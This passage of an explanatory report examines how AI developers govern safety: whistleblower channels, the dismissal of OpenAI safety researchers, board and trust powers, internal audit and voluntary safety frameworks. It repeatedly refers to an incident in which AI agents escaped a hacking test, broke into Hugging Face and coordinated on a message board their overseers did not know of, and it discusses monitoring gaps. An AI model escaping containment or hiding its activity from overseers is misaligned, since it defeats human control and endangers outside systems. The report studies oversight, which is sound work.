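OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. The policy gives staff an anonymous hotline, forbids retaliation and says they may go to government agencies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found in its July 2025 *AI Safety Index* that OpenAI was the only one of seven developers to have published its whistleblowing policy in full.

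In the October 2024 version of its safety framework, Anthropic offered staff an anonymous way to report breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and a route to the board if the report was about that officer. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement clauses to discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. Google and Meta have general codes of conduct that invite staff to report misconduct and forbid retaliation, but neither company wrote its code with dangerous models in mind.

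SB 53 now requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report to directors every quarter. That should make it harder for a warning to stall partway up the management chain, as happened before the Hugging Face break-in. But the company still investigates itself, and the channel doesn't let employees ask an outside expert whether a worry is justified.

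### The OpenAI dismissals

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

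OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the break-in. On October 9 it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It gave no further details, but said its work required a high degree of trust.

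OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. Constantin (2026) cites a letter by 20 House Democrats for this in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), the researchers were suspected of leaking model designs.

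The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. In an October 8 letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, they denied being the source of a September article in The Information about the difficulty of monitoring the company's Astra model, and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They also urged OpenAI to keep its most advanced models open to monitoring and to honour its promise to let outside safety auditors work inside the company.

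Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI accused her of getting into an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

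They say in their letter that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. That could be true even if OpenAI had good grounds for dismissing them. An employee who reads both accounts can't tell whether the offence was a Signal setting, a conversation with METR or an old email permission, so the safest response is to avoid all three. OpenAI may have legal or privacy reasons for withholding evidence about individuals, but it could still tell the remaining staff exactly which conversations with outside evaluators it allows.

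Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the case exposes the risks of self-policing. Koch helps AI whistleblowers for a living, but the argument doesn't depend on whether OpenAI retaliated, because the company itself investigated the staff, judged the evidence and decided how much of it to publish.

### Would the law have protected them?

A court applying SB 53 would first look at what Korbak, Balesni and Wang did in their jobs. Korbak and Balesni probably count as covered employees because they had investigated a serious incident. Whether Wang counts would depend on her actual duties, but section 1102.5 would protect her even if SB 53 did not, as long as she had reported a breach of the law.

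They would then need to have made a protected report, and there is little evidence of one in the public record. Conversations with METR and Redwood Research don't count, because neither is on SB 53's list of recipients. The letter of October 8 can't have caused the dismissals, because they had already happened. A warning to a manager would count if the employee reasonably believed that it revealed a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that OpenAI was breaking SB 53. "This model is getting harder to monitor" might not be specific enough, but "We promised in our framework to monitor this model and we aren't doing it" probably would be.

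If any of them gave such a warning, the law becomes much more favourable to them. The employee has to show only that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway for reasons unrelated to the report. Under section 1102.5, California also presumes retaliation when a dismissal comes within 90 days of a protected report, though the employer can rebut this. The 90 days before October 1 began on July 3, so they would include any report made during the Hugging Face investigation. But a protected report does not excuse separate misconduct, so an employee would probably lose if OpenAI could prove that they passed on model designs.

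Several facts that would decide the case are not public, including what the three shared, what OpenAI's rules said about sharing it, and whether any of them had given a manager a warning that qualifies. It would also help to know whether OpenAI tolerated the same behaviour in staff who hadn't raised concerns. In their letter, the House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain by November 13 what the researchers shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. As members of the minority party, they can't force the company to answer, but a court can order it to hand over documents.

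The federal bill would not have changed much, since its list of who can receive reports also leaves out independent safety organisations. The signatories of the 2024 letter had asked for a way to report to such organisations.

### Secrets and regulators

Companies have good reason to worry about leaks. A rival or a foreign government would pay a great deal for the design of a frontier model, and a spy could claim to be a whistleblower. Free Press Journal reported that, shortly before the dismissals, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. By this argument, protecting more people by law and letting them take information to more places makes theft easier.

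However, the law doesn't have to protect disclosures to the press. Staff can take their concerns to a regulator whose officials have security clearance and face prosecution if they leak. American intelligence agencies hold more dangerous secrets than OpenAI does, and since 1998 federal law has let their employees take urgent concerns to an inspector general and then to the intelligence committees of Congress. SB 53 also protects reports to the attorney general and federal authorities but not to journalists.

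Reporting to a regulator works only if the regulator understands the report and acts on it quickly. A state attorney general's office is staffed mostly by lawyers and would probably need outside help to judge whether a model can hide its reasoning. The EU directive gives authorities a reason to act by letting whistleblowers go public if they get no appropriate response within three months, or six in some cases. Someone who sees an imminent danger to the public doesn't have to wait. But even three months can be too long. If an employee had told a European authority in late May that OpenAI's agents were getting onto the internet, the authority could have replied a month after the Hugging Face break-in and still met its deadline.

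## Who inside a company should be able to stop a launch?

Even a warning that reaches the top of a company has no effect unless someone there is able and willing to stop the work. Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware companies, and Delaware law puts the board of directors in charge of the business. A majority of directors can order the chief executive to hold back a model, and can fire one who refuses. Whether either board would use this power to stop a launch depends on who picked the directors, what they are told, and what would happen to them afterwards.

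### What directors owe by law

Directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, and very little to the public. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, tested this by suing the company's directors. He argued that most investors own shares in many companies, so a company that profits by damaging the rest of the economy makes its own shareholders poorer. A Delaware judge dismissed the suit in 2024, holding that directors of an ordinary company should pursue that company's value even if its shareholders lose more on their other investments. On this reasoning, directors need to consider an AI catastrophe only to the extent that it would hurt their own company.

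Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious problems to the board. This rule comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health care company whose employees had paid doctors for referring patients. Shareholders can win by showing that the directors set up no such system or knowingly ignored the one they had, but not by showing only that the directors were careless.

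For two decades these claims nearly always failed. In 2019 Delaware's supreme court revived them in a case involving Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Its board had no food safety committee and did not regularly discuss food safety, although it was plainly the greatest threat to the company's survival.

Shareholders of Boeing used the same argument after the two 737 MAX crashes. They alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that managers had no regular duty to report on it. After the first crash, in October 2018, the directors mostly accepted the chief executive's assurances and left the plane flying. They first held a call about the crash more than three weeks later, and attendance was optional. The second crash came the following March. In 2021 a judge ruled that these facts, if true, could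 make the directors liable, and they settled for $237.5 million. Because the shareholders had sued on the company's behalf, the directors' insurers paid the money to Boeing, and the families of the dead had to bring their own cases.

A frontier developer whose board never discussed dangerous capabilities would risk a similar suit. But a board can satisfy much of the Caremark duty with a committee and a regular report, even if both are mediocre. Judges have also mostly enforced the duty where a company broke the law. When Citigroup's shareholders sued its directors for missing the danger in subprime mortgages, a Delaware judge treated that as a bad business decision and dismissed most of the case. Until recently, few safety laws applied to frontier developers. Under SB 53, a developer that skips a test promised in its safety framework breaks the law, so directors who knowingly allowed it would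 be in a position closer to that of Boeing's board than Citigroup's.

### What a public benefit corporation changes

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are public benefit corporations, whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its public share sale in November, gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Its directors must balance this purpose against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company affects.

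Public benefit corporation status mainly protects directors. If Anthropic's board shelves a profitable model because it is dangerous, an investor who sues over the lost profit will probably lose. But the law doesn't require the board to shelve it. In Delaware, a decision about how to balance profit against other interests stands if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and did not choose something that no sensible person would approve. Two boards could therefore see the same test results and legally make opposite decisions about releasing the model.

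Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the company's public purpose. Users, employees and neighbours can't. In a private company, shareholders need 2% of the shares, which would have cost $30 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation expected in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. In a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough, or about 22,500 shares at the November 20 closing price of $88.91 given in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The listing therefore made it possible for pension funds and rich critics to sue, though the standard for judging directors is still very forgiving. Investors who think the company is too cautious can also sue.

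A company can also give up its benefit corporation status. xAI, founded by Elon Musk, began as a benefit corporation in Nevada and had dropped the status by May 2024, but hardly anyone noticed for a year.

### If the chief executive wants to release

The five best-known developers answer the question of who could stop the chief executive very differently.

| Developer | Who chooses the directors | Who could stop a release the chief executive wants |
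|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust picks four of seven, and the founders can decide the other three | A majority of the board; the trustees only by changing the directors |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit | The foundation's safety committee, or the board |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, who is also chief executive | Nobody, for long |
| Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who hold about half the votes in its parent, Alphabet | The board, if they support it |
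| xAI | Musk, through SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026 | Nobody, for long |

Meta's directors could vote to hold back a model, but Zuckerberg has most of the shareholder votes and could replace them. Shareholders can still sue the directors of a founder-controlled company. In July 2025, on the second day of trial, Zuckerberg and other current and former directors settled a shareholder suit over Facebook's handling of user data. But that suit concerned events from years earlier, and a similar one would probably come too late to stop a launch.

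Google is different because the chief executive of its parent company, Alphabet's Sundar Pichai, can overrule the head of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. This helps if Pichai is the more cautious of the two, but he can just as easily tell a reluctant laboratory to move faster. DeepMind spent years negotiating for more independence from Google, partly to keep powerful AI out of the control of a single company, but Google ended the talks in 2021 without granting it.

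### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Trust is a group of up to five people with no financial stake in Anthropic. It holds a special share that lets it elect and remove directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by Anthropic's lawyers and published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes a design in which the number of directors the Trust could elect would rise over time. According to Zinner, it has been able to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026.

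The trustees can't directly forbid a release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing expressly denies them authority over day-to-day management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) describes the Trust as able to stop company decisions, but its main power is to replace directors, who would then have to order the launch stopped. That could take weeks, while a launch might be days away.

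The directors may not get to decide either. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, reads the filing as showing who can pause a release, and wonders whether that authority would hold if the company missed a revenue target. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power*, that he had seen no explicit mandate for management to defer to the board on such a question. The board can take up a question on its own initiative, but only if someone tells it the question exists.

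*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in early October, one of the four board seats the Trust fills was empty. That left three directors the Trust had chosen and three it hadn't: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. The charter at the time let the chief executive break ties, so a motion to stop a release that Dario Amodei wanted could have failed even if every director the Trust had chosen voted for it. Filling the seat removes this problem, but Zinner notes that one of the Trust's four seats has an extra approval requirement.

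The stock market listing gave outside investors little say. A single share belonging to the seven founders carries 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the three directors the Trust doesn't choose. Amazon and Google own about 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock, but their shares carry no general vote. The Trust's share has no expiry date, but Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the founders' share disappears after the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders left in it for 90 days.

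Ordinary investors can't vote out a cautious board, but the founders might be able to. Before the listing, a large enough majority of shareholders could abolish the Trust and remove the directors it had appointed, which critics call a kill switch. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new arrangements as letting the founders overrule the Trust with the help of employees, who get their own class of voting shares for certain limited matters. If that is right, the power to override the Trust has passed from investors to insiders. The founders may well be more cautious than Amazon would be, but a check on the chief executive is weaker if the chief executive's co-founders and staff can remove it. The agreement that governs the Trust isn't public, so outsiders can't check all the conditions.

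The trustees also choose their own successors, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The current four are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. None of them made their name in AI safety, and Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body rather than a safety body. To judge whether a model is too dangerous to release, the trustees would depend on what Anthropic's staff told them or on advisers they found themselves. According to KSL, the board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

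### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and later set up a commercial arm to raise money. In October 2025 it turned that arm into a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the corporation and can appoint and remove all its directors.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, could have fought the change in court but agreed not to after OpenAI accepted conditions. Under OpenAI's memorandum with California, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order changes to safety procedures and halt a release, even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. The directors of the business must ignore investors' interests on safety and security matters, according to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate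 Governance, 2026).

No other frontier developer has published as clear an answer on who can overrule the chief executive. But at OpenAI, the chief executive's decision stands unless the committee steps in. Stokel-Walker explains that an internal group assesses each model and recommends safeguards, and then Sam Altman, the chief executive, or someone standing in for him decides whether it is safe enough to release. The committee's part-time directors have to notice within days that Altman is wrong, using information that comes mostly from people who work for him. Days before the Hugging Face break-in, even OpenAI's incident leaders didn't know about the agents' message board, so the committee had little chance of hearing about it. There was also no launch for the committee to stop, because this was a test.

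Many directors of OpenAI's foundation also sit on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." OpenAI has tried to reduce the overlap. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who was one of Anthropic's first trustees, joined the foundation in September 2026. He too sits only on its board, though he can observe meetings of the commercial board without voting.

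If OpenAI broke its promises to the states, the attorneys general could act, but ordinary citizens could not. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars, tried to enforce its charitable purpose by suing over its turn towards profit. In May 2026 a federal jury in Oakland found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding, so the trial did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. Musk said he would appeal.

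The conditions could also change. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, told Fortune (2026) that he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement, should its structure make it hard to sell shares at a good price.

### When a board uses its power

OpenAI's old board had more legal power than almost any other in the industry. It answered to no shareholders, and its duty was to the company's mission. On November 17, 2023, four of its six directors fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave few details. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Many of them were about to sell shares at an $86 billion valuation, and the sale was in doubt without Altman. Four days after the firing, he reached a deal to return,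 and most of the directors who had fired him left the board.

The 2023 firing was an imperfect test of whether a board can stop a dangerous model. An outside review concluded that a breakdown in trust had led to the firing, not worries about safety. A clearer explanation might have kept some of the staff on the board's side. Holding back one model is also a much smaller step than removing a popular chief executive. But if a chief executive ignores an order to hold back a model, the board's only real answer is to fire him, and directors in the industry have known since 2023 that such a firing can fail. The board's power to stop a launch therefore depends on its power to remove the chief executive.

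Fried (2026) thinks that boards like this can fail in a worse way. He and Reiter describe OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that take money from profit-seeking investors and let self-appointed guardians decide how much profit to give up. They found only one earlier example, the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to leave the social mission to an independent board that chose its own members. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in Israeli settlements. Several American states sold their investments in Unilever, which then handed the Israeli business to a local firm. Investors lost money, and the local firm kept up the settlement sales that the board had wanted to end.

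An AI company's guardians could do something similar. If they halted a model and the researchers left to build it at a company with no guardians, the world would get the model anyway, with fewer safeguards. Fried and Reiter think Anthropic is less likely to end this way than OpenAI, because the kill switch gave its guardians a reason not to push investors too far. But the Trust was safer for investors because it was easier to overrule, which is little reassurance to anyone who wants it to stop a launch. One case about an ice cream company can't prove much about AI, but it suggests that a board planning to stop a launch should first find out whether the staff would stay.

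### The three lines model

Boards depend on the information they receive, and banks, airlines and hospitals have a standard way of improving it, called the three lines model. At an AI company, the researchers and product teams would manage the risks of their own work from day to day. A separate risk or safety department would set limits and challenge them. Internal auditors would check whether both groups were doing what they claimed, and report to the board.

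In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) at Arcadia Impact, a London non-profit, describe auditors who would report directly to the board and could in principle see any information in the company. Their head, the chief audit executive, would propose what to examine, and the board would approve the plan. Reporting to the board matters because a safety team that answers to the head of research may have to criticise the person who sets its budget.

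The auditors could work at three levels, and Gomez and colleagues compare what each would cost.

| What the auditors examine | Examples | How fast the findings go stale | Cost | Delay to launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Whether tests for dangerous abilities are valid, whether filters work | Fast | High | High |
| The systems around it | Access controls, logs, monitoring, incident response | Moderately | Medium | Medium |
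| Governance | Who can approve or override a release, how warnings reach the board | Slowly | Low | Low |

Suppose a developer has adopted OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts. Its auditors list the company's main activities and rank them by how much harm a failure could do. The alert rule ranks near the top, and the board agrees to an audit of it covering the last three months.

The auditors ask for the raw logs, not the safety team's summary. They find 400 severe alerts and pick 60 at random. In 45 cases staff had shown in time that the alert was false. In the other 15 the rule required staff to pause the run, and they did so in nine. The safety team could truthfully report that it had handled 90% of severe alerts correctly (54 of 60), but staff broke the rule in six of the 15 cases where following it was difficult. The auditors then compare the alerts with a list of every run in the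 period and find 12 runs that were not monitored and so could not have set off an alert. OpenAI had a similar gap before the Hugging Face break-in, and nobody could have found it by studying alerts.

Interviews show that five of the six failures happened at night, when one junior engineer was on call and didn't want to wake the head of research. The auditors recommend letting the on-call engineer pause a run without approval, and turning on monitoring automatically for every run. The managers responsible reply in writing with a name and a deadline for each fix. The report goes to the directors with its findings unchanged, even if the managers dislike them. Three months later the auditors check a fresh sample, because managers tend to believe they have fixed the problems. If the managers refuse a fix, the directors must decide whether to accept the risk, and the minutes record their decision.

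None of this lets an auditor stop a launch, but it makes it hard for directors to claim they didn't know about a danger. Under Caremark, directors who knowingly ignore a danger face much greater legal risk than directors who never heard of it. The board committee that companies promised the White House in September would at least give auditors someone to report to.

Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that internal audit has drawbacks. Major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a company that audits once a year will release about three between audits. Auditing more often takes more time from the safety staff whose work is under review. Few people know enough about frontier models to audit them, and most of those who do could earn more building them. Auditors who can see everything are also an attractive target for spies, so Gomez and colleagues suggest safeguards including tiers of access,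 secure rooms and permissions that expire. An outside firm would be more independent but harder to trust with secrets, so they favour a mixture, with a chief audit executive on staff who brings in outside specialists. They also discuss a concern raised by Jonas Schuett, an earlier advocate of internal audit for AI, that auditors may struggle to stay independent in a fast-moving company run by its founders.

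Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that the outside checks developers already buy cover governance or whether companies follow their own safety frameworks. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must make someone responsible for assuring the board that their risk management works, but they can choose how. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have internal auditors, but Nasdaq, where Anthropic listed, does not. At most companies, internal auditors spend much of their time on the accounts.

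### Moving the power elsewhere

Some doubt that better information will help if the same people keep the power to decide. Leo Strine, who wrote the Blue Bell opinion as Delaware's chief justice, draws on the history of tobacco, asbestos, opioids and leaded petrol in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025). He argues that companies often pay out the profits from a harmful product long before anyone makes them pay for the harm, so shareholders can do very well out of it. Large investors, he says, also press managers for quick returns and replace those who don't deliver them. He compares the result to a badly refereed football match, in which even the clean players are committing fouls by the second half. He thinks the people who run a company should understand and govern the AI it uses, and should never be allowed to plead ignorance, but he wouldn't rely on their good intentions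 without outside rules.

This history is persuasive, and it also shows how slowly the rules came. Oil companies began selling leaded petrol in the 1920s, and the United States finished phasing it out for cars in 1996. Leaded petrol did terrible harm, but society survived and could learn from the mistake. The worst AI accidents, if they are possible, might leave no one to learn from them, so a board may need to stop a launch before there is any experience to guide it.

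In *Firms as Political Entities* (2017), the Belgian sociologist Isabelle Ferreras compares today's company to a parliament in which only property owners can vote. She proposes governing it through two chambers, one for those who invest money and one for those who invest their labour. Management would need a majority in both. At an AI company, a release would then need the support of the people who built and tested the model.

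But workers at AI companies own shares too. If OpenAI's employees had had their own chamber in November 2023, it would have voted overwhelmingly for Altman. German law gives workers half the seats on the supervisory boards of large companies, and Volkswagen's workers held theirs throughout the years the company cheated on emissions tests. Workers' seats might do more for the ethics staff and junior engineers who now lose arguments quietly, particularly if votes were secret and didn't depend on how much stock each person held. Anthropic's employee shares are a small step toward what Ferreras proposes, but on Mowshowitz's reading, employees could use them to help the founders overrule the Trust.

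An ethics board brings in outsiders instead. *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (2023), by Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, covers the choices a company has to make about the board's responsibilities, legal form, members, decision-making and resources, including whether its decisions should bind the company. A board that only advises is easy to set up but also easy to ignore. Google announced an outside AI council in March 2019 and scrapped it nine days later, after employees protested about one of its members. In 2022 the ethics board of Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, voted against a trial of drones carrying them. Axon announced plans to develop such drones for schools anyway. Nine members of the board resigned, and the company put the project on hold. Their resignations influenced Axon more than the board's vote had, but also ended their say in its later decisions.

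Giving an ethics board a binding veto would solve that problem but create others. Its members might know too little, or use the veto for causes unrelated to safety. Unless someone outside the company chose the members, a chief executive who disliked their decisions could wait for their terms to end and have them replaced.

The last proposal leaves executives in control of launches but tries to change their incentives. Since 2024, after hackers broke into its systems, Microsoft has tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. But a badly chosen measure can reward executives even after a disaster. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig killed 11 people, nine of them employees of Transocean, which owned the rig. Transocean still paid its executives safety bonuses for that year, which it described as its best ever for safety. The bonus formula was based on how often accidents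 happened and how severe they might have been, and the company had done well on those measures.

Bonuses are also small compared with what founders own. Lichtenberg puts each Anthropic co-founder's holding at about 240 million shares, worth $21 billion at the November 20 price. If a successful launch raised the share price by 1%, each founder would be about $213 million richer. The 20% they haven't pledged to give away would still gain $43 million, far more than most boards would offer anyone for cancelling a launch.

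## Do companies' voluntary safety commitments bind them?

A chief executive who stands to gain billions from a launch is badly placed to decide how much risk to accept. Safety frameworks are supposed to help because companies set that limit in advance. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by the end of 2025, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

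A framework is a set of if-then promises. The company sets a threshold, a capability that would be dangerous, and tests each model for it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must have certain safeguards in place. A final rule covers what happens if the safeguards are missing, and in the strictest frameworks the company has to stop. More capable models need more protection, so a framework that worked would strengthen safeguards as capability grew.

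### One threshold, step by step

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself, and sets a High and a Critical threshold for each. A model crosses the Critical threshold for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also crosses the threshold if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a broad goal.

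To test for this, OpenAI gives the model hacking puzzles to solve and simulated networks to attack. If the results look worrying, specialists investigate further. An internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group then recommends whether to treat the threshold as crossed, and OpenAI's leaders decide. They have some room for judgment because the framework doesn't define how many systems count as "many".

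A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, such as protection against theft and against users who want help with an attack. A model at the Critical level needs them during development too, because it could do serious harm before release. OpenAI hadn't worked out what the Critical safeguards would be, and promised to halt further development until it had.

That promise helped bring about OpenAI's two-week pause in training in the summer of 2026, which is evidence that frameworks can influence a company even in a close race. But OpenAI had written the threshold, run the tests and judged the results, and it would also write the standard for resuming training.

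Testing can also be dangerous, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from a test of this kind. If a framework requires safeguards only after a model fails a test, it doesn't protect anyone during the test.

OpenAI had faced a quieter dispute in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it had rated High for hacking. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released the model without safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, which OpenAI's framework also required. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, and said it had complied with the law. The framework's wording was loose enough to dispute, and OpenAI had both written it and been the first to interpret it.

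### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, published in February 2026, removed the company's original promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. Some of the higher safety levels also required security that Anthropic thought no company could achieve alone. And its tests often gave ambiguous results, so it could not establish whether a model was dangerous.

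Anthropic replaced the old promise with one list of what it would do regardless of its rivals and another of what it thought the whole industry should do. It said it would publish safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. It still promised to delay a dangerous model, but only while it had a significant lead over other developers. Anthropic decides whether it has such a lead, and a company in a close race can honestly say it doesn't.

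Critics reply that this happens when a company sets its own rules. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, notes that Holden Karnofsky, one of the people who explained the change, had helped design the original policy. Gallagher thinks companies that write their own rules and judge their own compliance will predictably weaken them as the commercial stakes rise, but doesn't accuse anyone of negligence. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, complained of a "moving goalpost" and said such retreats had undermined frameworks across the industry.

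A promise to stop is useful mainly when stopping would hurt the company, and outsiders now know that Anthropic will reconsider such a promise as that moment approaches. Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would achieve little, and to its credit, it published the change and its reasons. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without clear justification, which makes it hard to tell whether they made those revisions in good faith or for convenience.

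Other developers have escape clauses too. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise. The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have since said they would support a pause if everyone paused together under verifiable terms. None has settled what would trigger the pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

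Several frameworks measure a model's risk against what competitors have already released. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could let standards slip everywhere at once. Suppose five companies each allow a new model to raise a novice's chance of making a biological weapon by up to 3 percentage points over existing models. If each company then releases two models, and every release adds 2 points, the novice's chance rises by 20 points without any company breaking its commitment.

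### From Seoul to the White House

Seven companies made safety commitments to the White House in July 2023, and others joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 signatories on the actions they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53% overall and 17% for protecting models from theft. Eleven companies scored zero on protection from theft, although some may have had good security they chose not to disclose.

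At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a larger group of companies promised to set risk thresholds and publish frameworks. They also promised that, in extreme cases, they would not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds. ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development* asked in its headline whether they would keep their word. Two years later, four of the signatories had weakened their promises to pause.

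On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the newest pledge, a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes it at length. Each company promises four layers of controls.

| Layer | What the company promises | What the pledge leaves open |
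|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment, and to ensure they don't hack into systems | How much capability is too dangerous |
| Internal checks | To empower a team to make sure the controls work and problems get fixed | Whom the team reports to day to day |
| Outside audit | To have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work | What the auditor may see and publish |
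| Board oversight | To give an independent committee of directors the reports from all these groups, and the job of seeing that problems get fixed | Whether the committee can stop a release |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards and accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

Later commentary often calls this document the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, use that name for a text with the same date and signatories, and Mascellino describes the same four layers. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and ordered federal agencies that day to use it. Some reports say the document is one page long and others say two, because the signatures are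 on a separate page.

The four layers closely resemble the three lines model, with an outside auditor added. They might have exposed the gap in OpenAI's monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in. But they contain no capability threshold or rule for stopping. The Seoul pledge had both, though it was vaguer about who would check. A company could satisfy all four layers while training a model that its own framework would once have forbidden, as long as its controls worked as intended.

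The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) found no stated consequences for companies that ignore the agreement, which Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said the agreement was only a start. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center replied that nothing short of legal liability, regulation and an end to the AI race would reduce the harm, according to Duball.

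The pledge has since gained some deadlines. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Dates make a voluntary promise much easier to check, since a journalist can ask each company who its auditor is once the deadline passes.

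### Grading the companies

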